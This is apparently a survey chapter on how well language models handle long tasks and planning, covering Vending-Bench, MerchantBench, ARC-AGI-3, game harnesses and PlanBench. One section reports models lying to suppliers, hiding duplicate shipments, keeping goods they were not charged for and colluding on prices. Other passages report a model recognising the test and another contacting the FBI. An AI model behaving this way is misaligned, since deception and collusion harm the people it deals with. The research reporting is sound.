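The best-known test of whether a model can keep a long task going is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and a machine with twelve slots, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find wholesalers, order by email, instruct a helper program to stock the machine, and set prices. Each of these jobs is easy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record but can keep notes.

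In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and the one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that failed.

Most of the breakdowns began in the same way. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed that the goods had arrived. The helper program could not find them and reported an error. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem, but the models went off in other directions:

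- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's.
- o3-mini began describing its actions in prose instead of using the required format, and accomplished nothing for about 1,300 messages.

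These runs are directly relevant to the reply to LeCun. The original mistake was small and easy to correct, but the models rarely corrected it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so once, after hundreds of despairing messages, when it noticed the date on a delivery email.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models broke down because their memory was full. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a smaller one. Nine averages are limited evidence, and a model could still do worse weeks later because a fact had dropped out of its context window. But the results count against the simple explanation that models fail when their context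 window fills.

### From breakdowns to full years

Later in 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind the test, replaced it with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. Each run covers a simulated year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored by the money in the bank at the end. Some suppliers overcharge or cheat, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model also has better tools for notes and reminders.

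The company estimated what good play could earn by working out a sensible strategy, which would make about $206 a day for most of the year. That comes to roughly $63,000, the figure that the research group Epoch AI also gives in its description of the test. It is a calculation, not the result of a person playing the game. The main scores as of September 2026 were:

| Model | Average balance after one year | Share of $63,000 |
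|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | under 1% |

According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with "no signs of performance degradation". They also get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. So the collapses of early 2025 no longer explain the top models' scores. If execution had been the only problem, a model that stayed on task all year should have come much closer to $63,000. Most of the gap is probably due to poor business judgement, such as not finding out early which supplier is cheap and which products sell.

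A model can stay coherent and still do badly, as Claude Fable 5.2 did by being consistently too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. These suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. But the model bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

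### Dishonesty in the same runs

The models' misconduct is further evidence that they can now carry out a plan, though not one their developers would want. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. This distinction matters because models often misremember prices.

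On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had really paid, cut them all by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes not to mention duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged for. It was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

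In a multiplayer version called Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a July game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

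Dishonesty does not seem necessary for a high score on Vending-Bench. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of any model, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. The results for Claude models, however, could suggest that dishonesty helps. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported better behaviour and lower scores than for earlier Claude models. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to lying and planning to control a competitor's supplies.

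### Running an online store

A newer business simulation, *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable picture of coherence. A model runs an online store for 365 simulated days and can act every 12 hours. The store can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843, based on real records from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. Sales show up quickly, but refunds and bad reviews come much later, so the model has to trace them back to an earlier choice of product.

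In July 2026, Shi and colleagues tested eight models three times in each of two harnesses, a minimal one and Hermes, which added memory, planning and the ability to run code. Each run started with 3,000 yuan, including a security deposit. Three people with no experience of online selling finished with 217,610 yuan on average. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human result, and its three runs varied widely. A simple program that followed fixed rules, replacing inactive products with ones from the daily market report, made 24,480 yuan. Six of the sixteen combinations of model and harness did worse.

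Many models did less and less as the year went on. With the minimal harness, Qwen3.7-Max took 68% of its opportunities to act in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not recover, and then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities, although it still had useful actions available. Models in the original Vending-Bench gave up in a similar way, but more dramatically.

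In other runs, models based a policy on one wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. In this simulation it doesn't, because each product has its own demand. The store shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty slots although 83 days remained. It discovered the mistake only after day 285, when the store was still open.

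The second view predicts failures like these, but it does not easily explain the results of GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal harness. Even in its least active 30 days, this model acted at more than 99% of its opportunities, and its results were the most consistent of any combination of model and harness. It still made only 40,890 yuan, less than a fifth of what the human beginners made. The human players handled about nine times as many orders. They moved to more expensive products as their cash grew, went back to cheap ones when that didn't work, and changed their stock with the seasons. A model can therefore be reliable and still fail to expand the business. There is separate evidence on early investment in economic games.

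The better harness raised final assets by 53% on average, which also suggests that model weaknesses were only part of the problem. None of the eight models belonged to the GPT-6 generation, so the gap may have narrowed by the end of 2026.

### Why software time horizons don't transfer directly

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The horizon of a decision in a game is instead measured in steps. Sinha and colleagues report that in METR's 2025 figures, the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months. By the compounding formula, halving the error rate per step every seven months would produce this growth. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the growth across recent model generations as roughly exponential, but noted that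 researchers dispute whether it extends to messier work.

There are good reasons for doubt in the case of games. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many decisions it contains, or how many of them are final. A model working on software can run tests, read error messages and restore earlier versions, so it gets many chances to fix its mistakes. A player in a game usually can't test a move beforehand or take it back afterwards. Software tasks also tend to have a fixed standard of success, whereas a player in a competitive game has to do better than opponents who may be improving too.

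Andon Labs finds that a straight line fits the record scores on Vending-Bench 2 well, with a gain of about $822 a month rather than the regular doubling in METR's trend. Dollars and hours are not comparable units, and a single machine can sell only a limited number of drinks. Still, once a model can run the machine for a whole year without breaking down, it has to buy and sell better to raise its score, because being able to run the machine for a second year would add nothing.

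## Third view: training, memory and search can close the gap

The third view holds that models play long games badly mostly because they lack practice at them, a good record of the game so far, or a way to try out moves before making them. On this view, developers can supply what is missing.

The best evidence for this view is that one model's score can change greatly without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of the low score to the harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used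 compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The low score was therefore not a fixed limit on what the model could do. But when better software raises the score, it may only be preserving what the model has worked out, or it may be doing some of the planning. A remedy designed for one game may not help in another. So it matters what each remedy adds, as well as how much it raises the score.

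### Adding search to a model

Tree search involves finding the legal moves, working out what position each one leads to and judging how good that position is. A chess engine has separate code for these jobs. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained one model to do all three.

The Google DeepMind model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Gemini, but learned only from text records of four board games. Given a chess position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from the chess engine Stockfish, so its training data already contained the results of search. When it simply chose the move with the best estimate, it played at an Elo rating of about 2923.

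In *external search*, a separate program calls the model again and again to explore the game. The program uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. It asks the model for the legal moves and their estimated values.
2. It follows a line of play, preferring moves with high estimates and moves it has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a new position, it asks the model to write out that position and estimate the value of each move there. If the reply is not in the right format, the program drops that branch.
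4. It carries the new estimate back along the line and updates the value of each earlier move.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then chooses a move.

With 100 repetitions the rating rose to 2988, and with 2,000 it reached 3209. A lead of 286 Elo points corresponds to scoring about 84% of the points in a match. The ratings are only estimates, partly because the version with search would be too slow for the fast games used to set the rating scale.

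In *internal search*, the model writes out its search in a single reply. The researchers converted search trees into text and trained the model to write searches in that form. In one chess position, its first estimates favoured a move to d6. It then wrote out its three best candidates, looked one step further along each, and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model also played better when instructed to do a larger search.

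The model learned internal search by predicting text, so next-token training can teach explicit lookahead when the text contains the search. This qualifies the first view, but ordinary game records don't contain the search. The method also needs a strong engine to label the training positions, and no such engine exists for a negotiation or an online store.

Search can also make up for a smaller model. *PokéChamp* (2025) adds the kind of tree search that chess engines use to a language model that plays Pokémon battles. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it won 64% of its battles against the best earlier language-model player, which used the much more capable GPT-4o. Search can therefore help even in games like Pokémon that, unlike chess, involve chance and hidden information.

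### Checking plans from outside

Kambhampati argues that models retrieve plans instead of constructing them, and proposes letting them guess and having other software check the guesses. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) calls this arrangement LLM-Modulo. The model may suggest plans, translate them into a formal language or help an expert write down the rules of the problem, but it never approves a plan.

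*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies this to travel planning. The model drafts an itinerary and converts it into a structured form. Several checkers, called critics, test it against the requirements and return any errors they find to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every critic or after ten rounds.

If the critics are correct, any plan they accept meets the requirements they test. They can't guarantee that the model will find such a plan within ten rounds, or that an accepted plan is a good one. In the game of banking and building, a critic that checks only the rules would accept a plan to bank six times and then build four times, which is legal but scores 12 points out of a possible 36. A critic could reject that plan for scoring too little only if it had a good score to compare it with, which means someone has already solved much of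 the planning problem. In a game against an opponent, the critic would also have to predict the opponent's replies. LLM-Modulo therefore suits puzzles and schedules better than contests.

### Giving a model better memory

The *lmgame-Bench* harness has parts for perception, memory and reasoning that experimenters can switch on or off to see which of these skills a model lacks. The benchmark's 2026 version covers 13 models and still finds weaknesses in reading the game from images, reflecting on mistakes and using long records.

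A memory can also hold examples of good play. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, built EpicStar to play StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. EpicStar looks up moments from won games at the same elapsed time and normally repeats the action from the one most like the present situation. At intervals, the language model reviews recent events and suggests other actions, which EpicStar uses when its memory supplies no action.

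Wu and Hu compared EpicStar with an earlier system that summarises recent events for the model. Against the game's level 5 computer opponent, GPT-4 Turbo won 75% of its games with EpicStar and 60% with the earlier system. Against level 6, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 15% with EpicStar and 8% with the earlier system. EpicStar also used about a seventh as many tokens.

But the memories came from five games won by a rule-based program. Without the language model's own suggestions, EpicStar still won 24 of 40 games at level 5, compared with 27 for the full system using GPT-4o mini, so most of its success at this level came from reusing the program's moves. At level 6, the model's suggestions seemed to matter more, raising wins from 7 to 12. The newest models in the study were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it can't show how much help a late-2026 model would need.

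Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, tested memory more systematically in July 2026. They used Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player improves a deck over a long series of battles. Cards chosen early affect fights much later, and the developer reports that people win only 16% of games at the lowest difficulty. For every decision, the harness writes a new prompt from five layers:

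- general instructions
- the current situation and the legal actions
- relevant facts about cards and enemies
- summaries of earlier games
- strategic advice for this kind of situation

The model never sees the full record of its earlier decisions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most basic version won 3 of 10 games. The version with a fuller prompt won 4, and the one that added the strategic advice won 6. Also adding summaries of earlier games brought no further wins. With only ten games per version, chance could easily explain the difference between 3 wins and 6.

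The advice also did not reliably help other models. The advice and game summaries together raised Qwen 3.6 27B's average score but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and neither model won any of its five games with or without them. Cheng and colleagues had derived this material from games played by Gemini, so it may have addressed Gemini's particular mistakes.

They also ran two public programs that keep adding to one long conversation, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both lost all five of their games, and in one run the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. The programs differed from AgenticSTS in other ways, and one often sent invalid actions, so the long prompts may not have caused the losses. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's ordinary coding software, had beaten a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2.

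### Pokémon with and without a harness

The Pokémon adventure games became a popular test of AI in 2025. The player explores a large world, trains a team and has to remember where to go next. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) review the early attempts in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. Claude needed 35,000 actions to complete a small part of one game. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished a game in 6,470 steps. These figures are a poor guide to which model was better, because the games, harnesses and ways of counting steps all differed.

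The PokéAgent Challenge, held in the second half of 2025, required every player to reach and defeat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game kept running while a model was thinking. An average human took 1 hour 22 minutes, and an expert took 18 minutes.

Without a harness, the leading models of the time made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations with characters. General coding harnesses such as Claude Code helped, but the models still lost track of how far they had got. The organisers' own harness provided route-finding, a store of knowledge and separate assistants for battles and puzzles. With it, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 6 to 21 hours.

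| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Expert human | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning entry | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry in which a language model played throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the organisers' harness | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Heatz used a language model to help train a faster player. The model made a rough plan by dividing the route into smaller goals and writing a script for each. The team trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, then used reinforcement learning to make the networks play faster.

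Karten and colleagues concluded that models could make no progress without a harness. By July 2026, newer models needed less help. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a harness that showed it only the game's images.

### Practice by self-play

Unlike a harness, training changes the model itself and can make it a better player. In *self-play*, the method AlphaZero used to learn chess, a model plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, and reinforcement learning strengthens the winner's behaviour. The opponent improves along with the model, and no human has to label good moves.

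*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models through self-play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and reports that this improves their reasoning on other tests. This transfer is useful, but it does not show that a model can manage a game of several hundred turns.

Training clearly works within a single game. For Pokémon battles, Karten and colleagues released records of 4 million games played by people and 18 million generated by their programs. The best programs trained on these records can compete with top human players. In the 2025 contest, teams that built on these programs took 13 of the 16 places in the finals. But they are specialist networks with at most 200 million parameters, and can only play Pokémon battles.

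A model's general ability does not reliably predict its skill at these battles. Karten and colleagues compared the battle results of 16 language models with their scores on 49 standard tests. The strongest correlation with any test was 0.77, and the average was 0.45. Some models with very high test scores did badly in battle. After a small mistake, weaker models often reacted rashly and made more, losing battles they could still have won. Training on separate questions gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Researchers have also trained language models on bargaining and on the empire-building game Freeciv, where the choice of reward raises further problems.

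### Writing a program that plays

A model with access to code can plan before the game and have a program make the moves. Two benchmarks based on the original StarCraft show the effect of this approach.

In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models play against one another. OpenAI's Astra won all 18 of its games at its very high reasoning setting, but Swerdlow judged that none of the models played above beginner level. He writes that a beginner using one simple early attack would have beaten them all. The models were poor at keeping up production and often sent soldiers into battle one at a time. OpenAI's models sometimes divided the work among several copies of themselves. The copy in charge of the army had no information about the others' plan for a larger force, so it attacked with each new unit. When Swerdlow helped direct the copies, they coordinated much better.

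Thinking also uses up time in this game. In a 43-minute match, Grok 4.6 wrote 11,138 tokens of reasoning, gave only six sets of commands and never produced a fighting unit. GPT-5.6 Sol won 72% of its games at medium reasoning effort and 61% at very high effort. These failures come partly from slow reactions, so they don't measure long-term planning alone.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) removes that problem. In October 2026, each model had one hour to write a StarCraft program in C++, starting from a program that could only collect minerals. The model could play practice games, read records of what had happened and revise its code. Its final program then played 13 others, including ten competitive ones written by people.

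GPT-6 Astra did best, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, each winning between 37% and 39% of their games. But Astra's programs won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs. Those programs had taken far longer than an hour to develop, so this result does not show the limit of what a model could write.

The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against strong opponents. Astra began playing strong opponents early in the hour, while its program was still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker programs and scored 37%. The correlation fits the third view, but there were only nine models, and a better model may also be better at choosing opponents.

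The two benchmarks use different opponents, so their win rates are not comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can often design a better strategy than it can carry out during play. Once the strategy is in a program, it no longer depends on the model ordering more workers at the right time. But the program can't change its strategy when an opponent does something new unless the model wrote it to do so.

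### The test on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test for the third view, because a player can't rely on practice at a familiar game. Players score only for levels they complete, and they score less if they use more moves than a typical human.

Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%. That score used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard harness.

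| Model | Date | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize found that, with the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, but this model did not. The model kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code of its own.

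The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no rivals who bargain or lie. A perfect score therefore shows that a late-2026 model can learn and plan in small unfamiliar worlds, but not how well it would do in a long negotiation.

### Who does the planning?

The obvious objection is that these results may be due to the harness rather than the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites one line of ARC Prize's results, in which the choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

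Every plan still comes from the model in the adapted harness. The harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long records, but it contains no maze solver or advice about the games. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose, open to every customer and clearly reported. The model also matters a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features.

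The objection has more force when the added software can play the game itself. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three small games with hidden information. Its system gives the model an *equilibrium strategy*, computed in advance, that no opponent can exploit. It also supplies ideas about what the model overlooked in earlier games and estimates of the opponent's habits. The system increased average winnings by 46% in a simple form of poker, 128% in Liar's Dice and 90% in the bidding game Goofspiel, compared with the same model on its own.

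Chen, Wang and colleagues also ran an equilibrium program without a language model, which helps to separate the contributions:

| Player | Average winnings per game, Liar's Dice | Average winnings per game, Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Equilibrium program alone | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| Language model with SAGE | 0.494 | 2.744 |

In Liar's Dice, the program alone achieved more than half the improvement, so it probably did much of the planning, rather than the model. In Goofspiel, the program did worse than the unaided model. An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. The model was much better at exploiting mistakes once it had an estimate of the opponent's habits.

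Defenders of harnesses can also reply that people use notebooks, calculators and computers, and that a company deploying an AI system cares about the whole system. This argument is reasonable for judging usefulness, but predicting how the language model will play with different software requires knowing what the model itself can do. The most informative experiments for this keep the harness and replace or remove the model, as the EpicStar and SAGE studies partly did.

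The distinction is less clear when the model writes its own tools. In one of ARC Prize's setups, a maze solver did the searching, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that solver after working out the rules and deciding that it needed one, without a human doing the planning.

### Whether improvements carry over to new games

If models could build and improve their own harnesses, they would depend much less on human engineers. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3 that autumn. Each model wrote a complete harness and used it to play five games. It then revised the harness twice, each time after studying the records of those games. The researchers tested every version on the same five games and on twenty others not used for the revisions.

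The experiment covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts for each, and produced 81 versions of a harness and 2,025 game evaluations. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 points on the twenty unseen games (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), so the true average gain on the unseen games could be zero. On those games, fifteen of the 27 harnesses improved and twelve got worse.

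Individual results varied widely. One revision by GPT-5.6 Sol improved how its harness managed memory and the number of moves, and raised the score on unseen games from 29 to 54. In another attempt, the same model replaced a continuous chain of reasoning with separate calls and short notes, which cut the cost per game from $31 to $7 but lowered the score from 44 to 22. OpenAI had also found in July that keeping the model's reasoning helped a lot.

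Part of the problem was that the models always changed the harness, although they were free to keep the existing version. All 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if each attempt had used whichever version scored best on the practice games. The average gain on unseen games would have been 4.5 points, and only five harnesses would have got worse. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new results.

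The study allowed only two revisions, based on five games, and more practice might give better results. Harnesses designed with human guidance have reached 100% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so both models can play far better than they did with most of the harnesses they wrote. But at least one of those projects used all the public games to choose its final design, so its score is not a fair test on unseen games either.

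Lehmann and Vahdati also had models play with harnesses written by other models. GPT-5.6 Sol's good harnesses did not help the weaker Terra and Luna, and those written by Claude Sonnet scored close to zero even when Sol played. GPT-6 Astra had much less trouble with both writing harnesses and playing. It scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with harnesses it wrote itself, slightly below the 99.9 it reached with a simple one that just kept its reasoning.

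## Can models write a long plan that works?

Single-player puzzles with fixed rules are the simplest place to compare the three explanations, because no other player interferes with the plan and a program can check every step. The first explanation predicts that models will fail to find plans that need lookahead. The second predicts that they will make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan, and the third predicts that training and tools will reduce both kinds of failure.

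### A plan that a computer can check

Researchers usually write these puzzles in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The domain file lists the possible actions and the kinds of facts that can be true. The task file lists the objects, the starting position and the goal. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false.

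The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. This is the action for placing a held block on another block:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A block is clear when nothing is on top of it. The other three actions are picking up a block from the table, putting one down on the table, and lifting one off another block. The hand can take a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear.

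Suppose C is on A, and B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Step | Valid plan | Plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Lift C off A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Put C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack A on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up B (impossible, because A is on it) |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack B on C |

The second plan reads well and achieves half of the goal by step 4. It fails because it completes the first half of the goal while B still has to move. A checking program carries out the plan one action at a time and rejects it at step 5.

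### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Kambhampati's group turned such puzzles into *PlanBench* (2022), a test for language models. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM did badly on Blocksworld, although no problem had more than five blocks and most needed at most eight actions. In a preliminary human baseline, people found an optimal plan 70% of the time.

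The group went on testing new models on the same 600 problems. It also used *Mystery Blocksworld*, which has the same problems with unrelated words in place of the usual names. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, give these scores for models that received no worked example:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
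| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% |

Kambhampati's retrieval argument predicts the older models' collapse after renaming. A milder explanation is that familiar words make it easier to keep track of what is happening. Valmeekam and colleagues partly tested this by adding a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms to the prompt, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems.

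A newer experiment gives the milder explanation more support. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld and changed nothing else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the normal names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer. The extra failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose preconditions were false, so meaningful names seem to help a model apply the rules correctly.

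OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was one of the first reasoning models, and its scores disproved the claim that language models could not solve these problems at all. It solved 37.3% of the blocks problems even when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) also reports a gain in a second domain, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems, and 52% after the names were changed.

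The model was still unreliable. On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which needed plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this 27% of the time and wrote a full plan anyway 54% of the time. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward solved each one in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

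PlanBench's results therefore favour the first view for models that answer immediately. They also show that training models to reason in writing could quickly change how well they plan, as the third view predicts.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple argued that reasoning models had a hard limit of their own. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

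- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
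- Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking puzzle.

The accuracy of the reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this collapse came at around eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution algorithm, so that they only had to follow it, made no real difference.

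Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that the results supported Kambhampati's critique and his own.

The fall is sudden partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. By the compounding formula, a model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. But a constant error rate can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 with twelve. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

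The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a short comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. It makes three main objections.

The first concerns output length. A long Hanoi solution takes a lot of text, and in one replication a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about twelve disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would have stopped early rather than made an illegal move.

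The second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models wrong on puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from their revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. They point out that the models were already mostly failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

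Lawsen's third objection is that listing moves is the wrong test. In a small number of trials, several models were asked for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. Both points seem partly right. The programs show that the models knew the procedure and could not carry it out move by move, as the second view claims, but they don't show that a model could solve a puzzle for which no standard program exists.

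In the later paper *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not be the obstacle. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of it taking turns began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

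The results on River Crossing changed greatly when the researchers used only solvable cases. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. The large puzzles can be solved by repeating a simple routine, but the small, tightly constrained ones require a search. Failure on the small puzzles fits the first view better than the second.

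*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) reports that MAKER, a system built around language models, got past the earlier limit on the Tower of Hanoi. It solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves. So on this puzzle, engineers could fix the problem of unreliable execution.

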